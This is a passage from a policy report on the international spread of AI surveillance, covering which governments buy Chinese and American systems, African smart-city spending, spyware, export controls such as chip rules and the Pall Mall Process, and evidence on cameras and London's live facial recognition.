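Beraja and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies benefited from subsidies and from domestic police contracts, which paid for development and gave them access to government data. Countries that invested little in AI themselves were also more likely to buy from China, as one would expect if a finished system makes up for missing expertise.

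### Which governments buy from China

The researchers next asked whether Chinese companies sold more to autocracies. They used Polity, a standard scale of how democratic a government is, to separate autocracies and weak democracies from mature democracies. They again used other frontier technologies for comparison, because a poor autocracy may import less of everything.

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after subtracting the same difference for other technologies (standard error 10.3 points). American exports showed no clear tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies.

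| Exporter | Years | Tilt, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2008–2021 | 22.2 | 2 to 42 |
| United States | 2008–2021 | −1.5 | −17 to 14 |
| China | to 2017 | 16.6 | −3 to 36 |
| United States | to 2017 | −23.0 | −43 to −3 |

The intervals are wide enough that China's tilt could be very small or very large, and the interval included zero when the researchers controlled for the buyer's legal system and religion. The American figure is also compatible with a modest tilt in either direction. A separate regression that tested the difference between the two exporters directly provides stronger evidence that they differ. The estimated difference was 32 points, with a standard error of 10.

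American companies' bans on sales to autocratic governments do not explain the difference, because American exports already leaned towards mature democracies before the first ban in 2018. Chinese aid does not seem to explain it either, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. The researchers could not test whether hidden subsidies or product quality explained it.

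China's surveillance deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries, so it did not sell mainly to autocracies. It stands out because American sales went mostly to mature democracies, which are richer and buy more of this technology overall. The average mature democracy in the sample had 18.2 import deals from all suppliers, compared with 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy.

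Feldstein's index of AI surveillance, updated in 2022, also recorded 97 countries with at least one of facial recognition, smart cities, data-driven policing and social media monitoring. Of these countries, 52 were democracies. The index recorded only known use, so it probably missed more in countries that hide their contracts, and it did not measure how much of a population the systems covered. It is evidence that democracies buy these systems, but not that they use them as intensively as China does.

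Democracies also buy from China. Marseille planned to use thousands of cameras from ZTE in a project that would analyse data to predict crime. *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*, by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, reports that a monitoring project had counted 535 facial-recognition projects in Brazil by April 2026, which could affect more than 97 million people. Brazil's data protection law exempts processing for public safety. A Brazilian law professor told CIVICUS that mayors and city councils sign contracts with private companies without public consultation. Voters who could remove a mayor over such a contract may therefore not know it exists.

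### Unrest and imports

Autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When news reports of unrest in a country rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by 7.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.1. Allowing for each country's own trend raised the estimate to 9.4 points, with a standard error of 4.7. The first estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, and the second narrowly reaches it.

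The increase in imports that Beraja and colleagues describe as "following" unrest appears in the same calendar year as the unrest. They found no significant increase one or two years later, and no rise beforehand. Annual data cannot show whether the protests or the contracts came first within that year. Large public contracts also take time to negotiate, so some of the deals were probably under way before the unrest began. However, the pattern did not appear for mature democracies, for American surveillance exports or for other Chinese technologies. Chinese arms sales did show a similar pattern, which fits the idea that governments were buying tools of control.

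The measure of unrest comes from a database that sorts news events automatically. It includes threats, sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence, so a diplomatic quarrel or a corruption inquiry could raise a country's score.

The study also found that elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. This does not prove that the imports caused the decline. A ruler who wants more control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition, and Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from such a policy. Imports from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate was less certain. Of the 21 countries with high Chinese imports during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with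 five of the 23 with low imports, a difference of about four countries.

The evidence throughout relies on public announcements, which is a weakness because companies may not disclose sales that would embarrass them. American companies may have more reason than others to stay quiet. The researchers excluded the United States and repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world, and the results were very similar. However, there is no way to correct for secret sales by companies in all countries.

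### African purchases since then

The best recent evidence on buyers is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, which the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, and the African Digital Rights Network published in March 2026. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that the 11 countries' governments have spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking. Ozibo's *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (2026) puts the minimum at $2.1 billion.

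Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, which together made up more than half of the total. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per resident, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. According to iAfrica's *AI Surveillance Spending Tops $2 Billion Across 11 African Nations*, Nigeria got 10,000 smart cameras for its money. That is over $47,000 per camera, far more than a camera costs, so most of the money must have gone on other parts of the package or on high prices.

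The true total is probably higher, because surveillance spending is often secret. The IDS researchers had no figures for two of the 11 countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine. The available figures may also be uncertain. CIVICUS cites a 2025 African Digital Rights Network report that put Zambia's spending on Chinese safe-city programmes above $350 million, but the 2026 study ranks Kenya third with a much smaller amount. Zambia may be one of the two countries without a figure, or the two reports may cover different spending.

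The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. The study was designed to map Chinese surveillance, so this finding is weak evidence about countries outside the sample. CSIS lists five other African countries with Chinese smart-city systems: Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa.

African governments also buy surveillance technology other than street cameras. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) found that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spent at least $1 billion a year on contracts with American, British, Chinese, European and Israeli companies. This total and the earlier one cover different products and periods, so comparing them cannot show whether spending has risen or fallen.

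Buyers can use a surveillance system for purposes not named in the contract, so a government can acquire the means to follow its critics without asking a vendor for them. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the 2026 study's section on Algeria, told iAfrica that systems introduced to fight crime and manage traffic had become mainly tools of the security forces.

### Mixing suppliers

Many governments buy different parts of a system from different countries. Feldstein notes that those with money do so to avoid depending on one supplier. Saudi Arabia used Huawei and the American cloud companies, along with facial-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and surveillance systems from the British arms manufacturer BAE.

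Iran has fewer suppliers to choose from, but it also combines systems from more than one country. In February 2026 the free-expression organisation Article 19 reported that China had supplied Iran with facial recognition, internet filtering equipment and other surveillance tools, according to Global Voices. *Le Monde* and Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, found that Iran had also acquired FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition system. Although Russia exports surveillance software, it depends on Chinese hardware. In 2024 up to 80% of the cameras in use there were Chinese products sold under Russian brands.

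Israeli, European and American companies sell both whole systems and more specialised products. Bencherif writes in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that much of Africa's smart-city equipment comes from China and that the other layers of these systems come mainly from Israel, though he does not name the companies. According to CIVICUS, a British company won a contract for a smart-city system in Phuket, Thailand, with links to international databases for facial recognition and wanted persons. The French company Idemia sells governments software that scores airline passengers by risk. Police in Brazil, Colombia, Chile and other countries in the region have used Clearview AI, an American tool that searches a database of photographs taken from the internet.

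Clearview's product lets a police force without a good national register of faces search photographs that people posted themselves. The vendor supplies the reference data as well as the software, so the force depends even less on its own records.

In September 2025, Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab and several news organisations published findings from more than 100,000 leaked internal documents of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had supplied internet control systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Its equipment is installed in the networks of phone and internet companies, where it inspects traffic, blocks websites and detects tools that people use to get round the blocks. The documents are better evidence than press releases because the company did not write them to impress customers, but they cover only one firm.

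Pakistan's surveillance continued after one of its suppliers left. Feldstein recorded the country's purchase of an $18.5 million monitoring system from the Canadian company Sandvine. According to Amnesty, after Sandvine pulled out, the Chinese company Geedge supplied a replacement that used components from American and French companies.

### Commercial spyware

Commercial spyware infects a phone and can read encrypted messages when the owner writes or opens them, which cameras and network filters usually cannot do. Vendors sell the software to government agencies, often with the means of infection and technical support, so this trade resembles the sale of a smart city on a smaller scale. In April 2026 the British government estimated that about 100 countries had bought such tools.

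That figure is a count of countries and doesn't show how many people each one targets. An agency may use spyware against a few suspects with a judge's approval or against every prominent journalist in the capital. CIVICUS reports that vendors have built machine learning into spyware since the 2010s, and that the machine learning can help attackers choose victims, find software flaws and get past passwords. But spyware worked before language models existed, and much of its value comes from secret flaws in phones.

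### Systems that disappoint

Feldstein found that AI surveillance had yet to meet expectations in many countries, and suggested that some lacked the capacity or expertise to run it, or had incompatible equipment. Pakistan's government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, but crime in Punjab, the surrounding province, stayed flat or rose over the next several years. The purchase brought no obvious improvement, but the provincial figures are a poor test of the cameras, because Lahore holds only a small part of Punjab's population and crime might have risen faster without them.

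In Kenya, a smart-city project had barely started after 13 years because of legal and logistical problems, yet the country was still the third-largest spender in the IDS study. Kenya also bought a border security system from the Swiss company Travizory in 2023 and, according to CIVICUS, reportedly replaced it in 2025, although Travizory's system has operated in Seychelles since 2021. Many governments that bought surveillance tools during the pandemic either never fully put them into use or were disappointed by the results.

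Because of these failures, estimates of how far the capability has spread may be too high. Beraja and colleagues counted deals when companies announced them, and the IDS researchers counted money. Neither measure falls if the cameras break, the face register is incomplete or the command centre has no trained staff. A vendor's support contract should prevent some of these problems, but only while the buyer can pay for it.

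Some buyers may be satisfied with a system that works badly, since visible cameras may be enough to make people think they are being watched more closely than they are. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called the government's Chinese surveillance technology largely "security theater", meant to intimidate the public without making it much safer.

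## Laws and controls meant to slow the spread

An interior ministry that wants to watch its critics needs chips, a model, equipment such as cameras or spyware, and data about people. Governments have written controls on each of these and on how they are used, and most of the controls apply to sellers. A country has no authority over another country's police, but it can forbid its own companies to supply them.

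### Chips

The United States requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Anderljung and Hazell note that the US tightened its controls in October 2022 to prevent what it considered Chinese misuse of AI, including domestic surveillance.

Whether a chip sale needs an American licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips go. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers need a licence to ship to about 40 countries, and to supply a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls for the Commerce Department, confirmed the ownership rule on 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences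 during an 18-month gap in enforcement, though Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed.

BIS can also grant the licence. In January 2026 it switched from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for sales to China of chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200. Less advanced chips fall outside the controls, and President Trump said in November that selling them was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

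A Chinese company could still rent advanced chips in another country's data centre. BIS released an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. The rule requires sellers to get a licence before supplying any data centre that will give companies from the restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also extends the licence requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It was due to take effect on 19 November, so there is no evidence yet of its effects.

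A limit of 750 chips seriously hinders training a frontier model but barely hinders running a small classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token. The table assumes that a frontier training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that a classifier with 100 million weights is enough to sort posts by political grievance. It also assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a gaming card 10¹³. It uses the earlier examples of a contractor with 100,000 labelled posts and a million people who together write 2.5 billion tokens a day.

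| Job | Operations | Time on 750 H100s | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 53 years | over a million years |
| Train the classifier on the labelled posts | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | under a second | 30 minutes |
| Sort one day's messages | 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 2 seconds | 14 hours |

A developer with 100,000 H100s could train the frontier model in about five months. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a third each year, a developer limited to 750 H100s could do the same about four and a half years later. The limit would not affect the agency with the classifier, because even a model with 30 billion weights would need only about five H100s to read the day's messages.

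Chip controls can still slow surveillance indirectly. If the controls delay Chinese developers in training strong models, the open-weight versions also come out later, and an agency has to wait longer for a model that can carry out a long financial investigation.

Smuggling weakens the controls even on frontier training. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that intermediaries sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that would be 50,000 chips, enough to train the frontier model in less than ten months. The November rule requires data centres and exporters to check who owns their customers. But it counts computing power within one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Chips scattered this way are difficult to use for a single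 training run, but they can easily run separate copies of a finished model.

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Commerce Department said these systems did not pose the same security risks. Recommenders infer what each person cares about, and a ministry wants the same information about its critics, so the exemption suggests that profiling was not the main concern.

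### Model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 chip rule.

The control would have done little about surveillance even if BIS had enforced it. It did not apply to published weights, and American export law generally does not cover software that anyone can download. It would have protected models that careful developers already keep on their own servers, mainly against theft or transfer abroad. A law against publishing weights would go further, but it would bind only developers in the country that passed it. An American ban would deprive American users of domestic open-weight models, but foreign police forces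 would still have many to choose from because many of the leading ones are Chinese.

### Finished systems

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods, and each licenses exports under its own law. Between 2011 and 2019 they added equipment for intercepting mobile phones, systems that install and control spyware, internet monitoring systems, and software that police use to analyse intercepted communications. These entries remain the common basis for national controls, but the arrangement has no enforcement body.

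National licensing can affect an individual company. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team, which then had to ask permission for each sale outside the European Union. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry on its control list. China is not a member. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, calls the arrangement "slow-moving" in *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy* and recommends that the United States build an alternative.

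It is also hard to write an entry that covers only the harmful product. Security researchers feared that the 2013 entry on spyware would force them to get a licence before telling a foreign company about a flaw in its software, and the members narrowed the entry in 2017. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *misuse-use tradeoff*: a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse.

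Suppliers need a licence to provide specified American goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the US Entity List. By July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added 103 organisations for human rights reasons, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). One was Hikvision, which BIS listed in 2019 over the repression in Xinjiang. A listing restricts a company's purchases from the United States but not its sales to others, so Hikvision could still supply cameras for African smart cities financed by Chinese loans if it found parts elsewhere.

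A listing seems to hurt a company. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites lobbying records showing that the Israeli spyware company Candiru, which BIS listed in 2021, hired a Washington law firm to get itself removed from the list. In April 2025 an American company bought Candiru for $30 million, reportedly to get around the restrictions. The list is still in active use, and the Commerce Department has threatened new listings in response to evasion of the November chip rule.

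Under a rule the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in July 2024, exporters would have needed a licence to send facial-recognition systems, or software "specially designed" to match faces, to many countries. The proposal left out software that unlocks a phone or a car, and software that detects a person without identifying them. BIS said it was targeting mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

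Exporters had already objected to controls of this kind when BIS asked for views in 2020. They argued that the technology was widespread, a list would soon be out of date, and broad controls would harm American companies. Half of the 22 respondents preferred controls on particular uses and users. Chinese and Japanese companies also sell facial recognition, so most buyers could still have bought it elsewhere under the proposed control. BIS expected the whole package to produce fewer than 200 licence applications. In August 2026 the Federal Register's page still listed the package as a proposal, with no sign of a final rule, so it seems never to have become law.

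### Spyware and the Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to reduce the spread and abuse of commercial hacking tools, including spyware. It has produced two documents. The first, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), is by its own description "voluntary and non-binding", and 27 countries have signed it. The second is a set of guidelines for companies, published on 11 November 2026.

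Under the first British and French guidelines for commercial hacking firms, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that the guidelines contain no penalties and that any pressure on companies is expected to come from the governments that buy their tools and license their exports.

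Fourteen of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed the guidelines. *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, a Greek news report by Dnews, lists them: Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Greece, where spyware abuse caused a major scandal, did not sign. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, had not joined the process by July, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026).

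There is little sign that the earlier code changed anything. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2026), from an association of technology companies, cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence of signatories handling these tools differently. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, says governments are acting at home but have no clear way to track or report it. The process could therefore be having an unseen effect. Signatories do have practical guidance from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) explains how they can apply export controls to hacking tools.

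Critics disagree about whether a weak agreement is better than none. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former United Nations human rights expert, argues that the process makes spyware respectable by setting terms for its use. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, wanted the guidelines to require kill switches that would let vendors disable their products, but it remains in the process. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, credits the process with starting debates that governments had not had before. She also thinks many governments consider spyware too important to national security to accept outside supervision. If she is right, a stricter text would have had even fewer signatures.

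Vendors also use intermediaries to avoid national controls. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes a reseller that the Israeli vendor Quadream set up in 2017 to sell its spyware outside Israel and bypass EU export controls. In 2021, Bangladesh bought spyware through two intermediaries, the second of which was a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. Both cases come from the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, which argues that regulators can hardly supervise companies when so little about them is public. The new guidelines do cover resellers, brokers and investors.

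Stricter rules can also push the spyware trade elsewhere. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* reports that growing demand and tighter regulation elsewhere, particularly in Europe, are leading to new hubs in India, alongside established suppliers in Malaysia and Singapore. European regulation therefore seems to have some effect on vendors, but it may do little to protect the people whose phones they infect.

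### Data

American law is stricter about selling Americans' data to foreign governments than to the US government. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred companies from selling sensitive data about Americans in bulk to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. For precise location histories, "bulk" means data from more than 1,000 devices. Brokers that break the rule risk civil and criminal penalties. Barred buyers could get around the rule by purchasing through a company elsewhere, so it requires brokers to forbid their foreign customers from reselling the data to the listed countries, but brokers have few ways to check whether those customers comply.

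No comparable rule stops American agencies from buying the same histories. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

The European Union's data protection law applies as soon as a company collects personal data. The company needs a legal basis for holding the data and may not keep it longer than its purpose requires. The law works less well against companies with no presence in Europe. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, which has no office in the EU, a total of more than €90 million over its database of faces. Clearview maintains that the law does not apply to it. National security agencies also fall largely outside the law.

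### End use

Some export controls apply to a product only because of how the buyer intends to use it. The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821), in force since September 2021, puts the Wassenaar list into EU law and adds Article 5, which covers surveillance products that are not on the list. An exporter needs authorisation for such a product if its national authority warns that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

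Article 5 can cover a new product without years of negotiation over a list, but it works only if someone finds out how the customer intends to use the product, and vendors gain nothing by investigating closely. Each member state also decides for itself which exporters to warn, so a company could try to export from a state with less strict checks. Even a public count of refusals would not show how much Article 5 slows the spread, because a refused buyer may have found another supplier.

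The clause also has a gap for smart-city technology, because it covers only products specially designed for *covert* surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. The European Commission said in its 2024 guidelines that cameras filming people in public spaces do not meet this definition. Facial-recognition software that analyses stored footage might meet it if the vendor designed it for covert use, but a vendor can argue that the surveillance is not covert because everybody can see the cameras.

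The EU AI Act bans some surveillance practices within the EU, but not the export of systems built for them. Since February 2025 the banned practices have included building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs, using biometrics to infer people's political opinions, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act applies to systems that companies put on the EU market or into service there, to people and organisations in the EU that use AI, and to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. The bans therefore do not apply if a French company builds a banned system and sells it only to a foreign ministry, which runs it on its own servers. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the bans to such exports, but the final law left this out. The bans might apply if the French company runs the system for the ministry from France,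 because the company would then arguably be using it within the EU.

The July 2024 American proposal also had an end-use part, which would have required a licence to export anything on the American control list to a "foreign-security end user" in a country that the United States has put under an arms embargo or treats as a sponsor of terrorism. The term covered any body with the power to arrest, detain, monitor or search, including town police forces, and private companies doing such work for the state, but not fire and ambulance services. BIS would have refused applications by default where it saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse. Unlike a control on cameras, the proposal would have covered ordinary servers and software on the list, but only if the exporter knew who the end user was.

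Controls on domestic use are rarer. The Federation of American Scientists describes ordinances in 15 American cities that require officials to tell the public how they will use a surveillance technology before they fund, buy or deploy it. Oakland, California, set up a privacy commission as part of this process. Unlike export controls, these ordinances bind the police force that uses the technology, no matter who made it.

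### Restricting access or preparing for it

Most of these controls delay the spread of a capability at best. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should accept this and use the delay. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

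Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of target. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models can do at a given time, and reaching it takes ever more chips. A *fixed-capability target* is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Because of the access effect, the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling after someone first achieves it. Chip controls can limit how many countries train frontier models, but Toner calls them useless for stopping someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement". She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the related point that nuclear controls were costly but at least somewhat enforceable,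 because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She wants governments to use it to build defences, for example by helping power companies secure their networks or by stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion. It recommends adaptation alongside limits on diffusion, which become harder to maintain as the number of developers grows.

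Supporters of restricting access argue that enough people want to do serious harm, that defences are not ready, and that a single attack could kill thousands or more. Toner largely accepts these premises. Supporters conclude that a society relying on preparation alone is betting that it will finish in time. Toner concedes that fast progress could make the buffer too short, and she supports limited restrictions that lengthen it. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how long a restriction can last and how much intrusion it would justify.

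Her examples are hacking and biological weapons, and the case for restricting surveillance is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Repression harms people continuously, so a two-year delay spares them two years of it even if nobody uses the time to prepare, and the delay might cover an election or a protest movement. This favours restricting capabilities that have not yet spread, such as long investigations. But many surveillance capabilities are already available to anyone with a gaming graphics card. Keeping those from less careful developers and users would mean monitoring who owns ordinary computers and what they run, and a government that built such a system could use it against its critics.

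### When the threat is the victim's own government

Toner's plan relies heavily on governments wanting to protect people. A state may willingly secure its power grid against terrorists, but it has no such interest in securing a protester's phone against its own police. That protection then has to come from companies, judges, legislators and foreign governments.

Encryption offers the most direct protection. If only the sender and recipient can read a message, a ministry cannot collect readable messages in bulk from the phone company, no matter how little it costs to run a model that could analyze them. The ministry can still infect individual phones with spyware, but it has to choose its targets. It can also often see who contacts whom, even when the messages are encrypted. Governments can also attack the encryption itself. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from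 British users after Britain reportedly ordered it to provide access to their data.

Data minimisation means collecting less and deleting it sooner. A transport authority that erases its footage after three days has only three days of it to hand over. Deletion still protects people after a change of government, when a promise not to misuse the footage may no longer hold. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they gained control of biometric systems that foreign donors had helped to build for the previous government. The drawback is that deleting footage to protect protesters also deletes evidence that might have identified a murderer.

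Courts can require a warrant, exclude unlawfully obtained evidence and order compensation. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. The force later resumed using the technology under tighter rules. The case depended on a claimant who knew about the cameras. People whom an algorithm flags may never find out, so a duty to notify them afterwards would help more cases reach court.

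A ban on buying data without a warrant would help in countries where agencies obey the law. It would be easier to check than most limits on AI, because a purchase leaves a contract and an invoice. An agency could still demand the records by law, but it would have to justify the demand to a judge.

These protections are easiest to adopt while courts are independent and legislators can still refuse the security services. Under a government that already controls the courts and the legislature, people depend more on outside help, such as encrypted apps that work when the state tries to block them and visas for those who have to leave.

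## Effects on crime, policing and political repression

Police forces argue that surveillance prevents crime, and if they are right, limiting it could lead to more crime. Their evidence is stronger for ordinary cameras than for the AI that now analyses the footage.

### Cameras, face matching and crime

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 40 years of research on closed-circuit television, using studies that compared changes in crime in places that got cameras with changes in similar places that did not. Crime fell by about 13% in the places with cameras relative to the others. The largest reductions were in car parks, and residential areas also benefited. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, cameras reduced crime more when someone actively watched the screens and when the authorities combined them with other measures.

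These results concern cameras and human viewers, not AI. The finding about active monitoring gives some reason to hope that continuous monitoring by software would do better, but Australia's Victorian Government noted in its summary of the review that the newer monitoring technologies were still untested. The research organisation 3ie, which appraises such reviews, gives the one by Piza and colleagues a confidence rating of "Low". Authorities also tend to install cameras after a bad year, and crime often falls after such a year even without them, so some of the measured reduction may not be due to the cameras.

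*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) covers 268 cities, which adopted facial recognition at different times, from 1997 to 2020. The researchers compared the change in violent crime after a city adopted the technology with the change over the same years in cities without it. If homicides fell by 10% in the first group and 6% in the second, for example, the researchers would attribute the difference to the software. Felony violence and homicide fell more in the cities that adopted facial recognition, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow.

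This method gives the wrong answer if cities took other steps against violence, such as hiring detectives, when they bought the software. The cities that adopted it earliest saw the largest reductions. That may be because their police had longer to learn how to use it, but early software was much worse at matching faces, so the pattern is a reason for some doubt. The date of adoption also doesn't show how much a force used the technology. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit that they had used it only nine times in a year to look for violent crime suspects.

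An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022), reached a different conclusion about race. It compared arrests in 1,136 American cities in 2016 and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for White people. Because it covered only one year, it cannot fully separate the software's effect from the habits of the departments that buy it. Both studies could also be right, because the later one looked only at arrests for violent offences, and the software might widen disparities in arrests for lesser offences.

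### What London's cameras find

London's Metropolitan Police publish unusually detailed figures on live facial recognition. Cameras on a van or a lamp post film people as they pass, and software compares each face with a watch list. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the results of each deployment of live facial recognition, which usually used a watch list of 17,000 to 18,000 faces. The entries from January to the end of August total about 4 million faces scanned, 1,230 arrests and 13 false alerts, or about one arrest for every 3,250 faces scanned and one false alert for every 300,000.

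The busiest deployments were at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in late August. Police credited the cameras with 121 of the event's 636 arrests, about twice as many as in 2025, according to Arab 48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). Forty-four of the people arrested were wanted over violence against women and girls. The deployment record lists slightly more arrests, 129, and one false alert from about 293,000 faces.

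Two other London trials show how much results depend on where police put the cameras and whom they look for. In Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). Between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned a similar number of faces at busy railway stations. This led to one alert, which was false, and no arrests. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the trial cost more than £320,000.

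London's experience is good evidence that face matching finds wanted people, but weak evidence that it reduces crime. Some of the people the cameras found would have been caught later, and the British government has admitted that it keeps no central record of convictions from live facial recognition. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, reports that crime fell significantly around Croydon when the fixed cameras were installed. But the government also says that knife crime has fallen by 11% since the last general election (Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). Without figures from similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of Croydon's improvement would have happened anyway.

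### Wrongful stops and arrests

Between September 2024 and September 2025, facial recognition cameras in London scanned more than 3 million faces and wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black. Police arrested none of the ten. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said the sample was very small and the racial imbalance was not statistically significant.

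The likelihood that the imbalance arose by chance depends on who walked past the cameras. If 30% of them were Black (more than twice the Black share of London's population) and the system were equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 600 such years. If half the passers-by were Black, it would happen about once in 18. Ten cases are therefore enough to justify concern. The software may not be the only cause, because a watch list that contains many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances to resemble someone on it.

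A false alert can be serious even without an arrest. In February 2024 the system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson near London Bridge. The South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force in court. In April 2026 the court ruled that the force's use of the technology was lawful, and Big Brother Watch backed an attempt to appeal.

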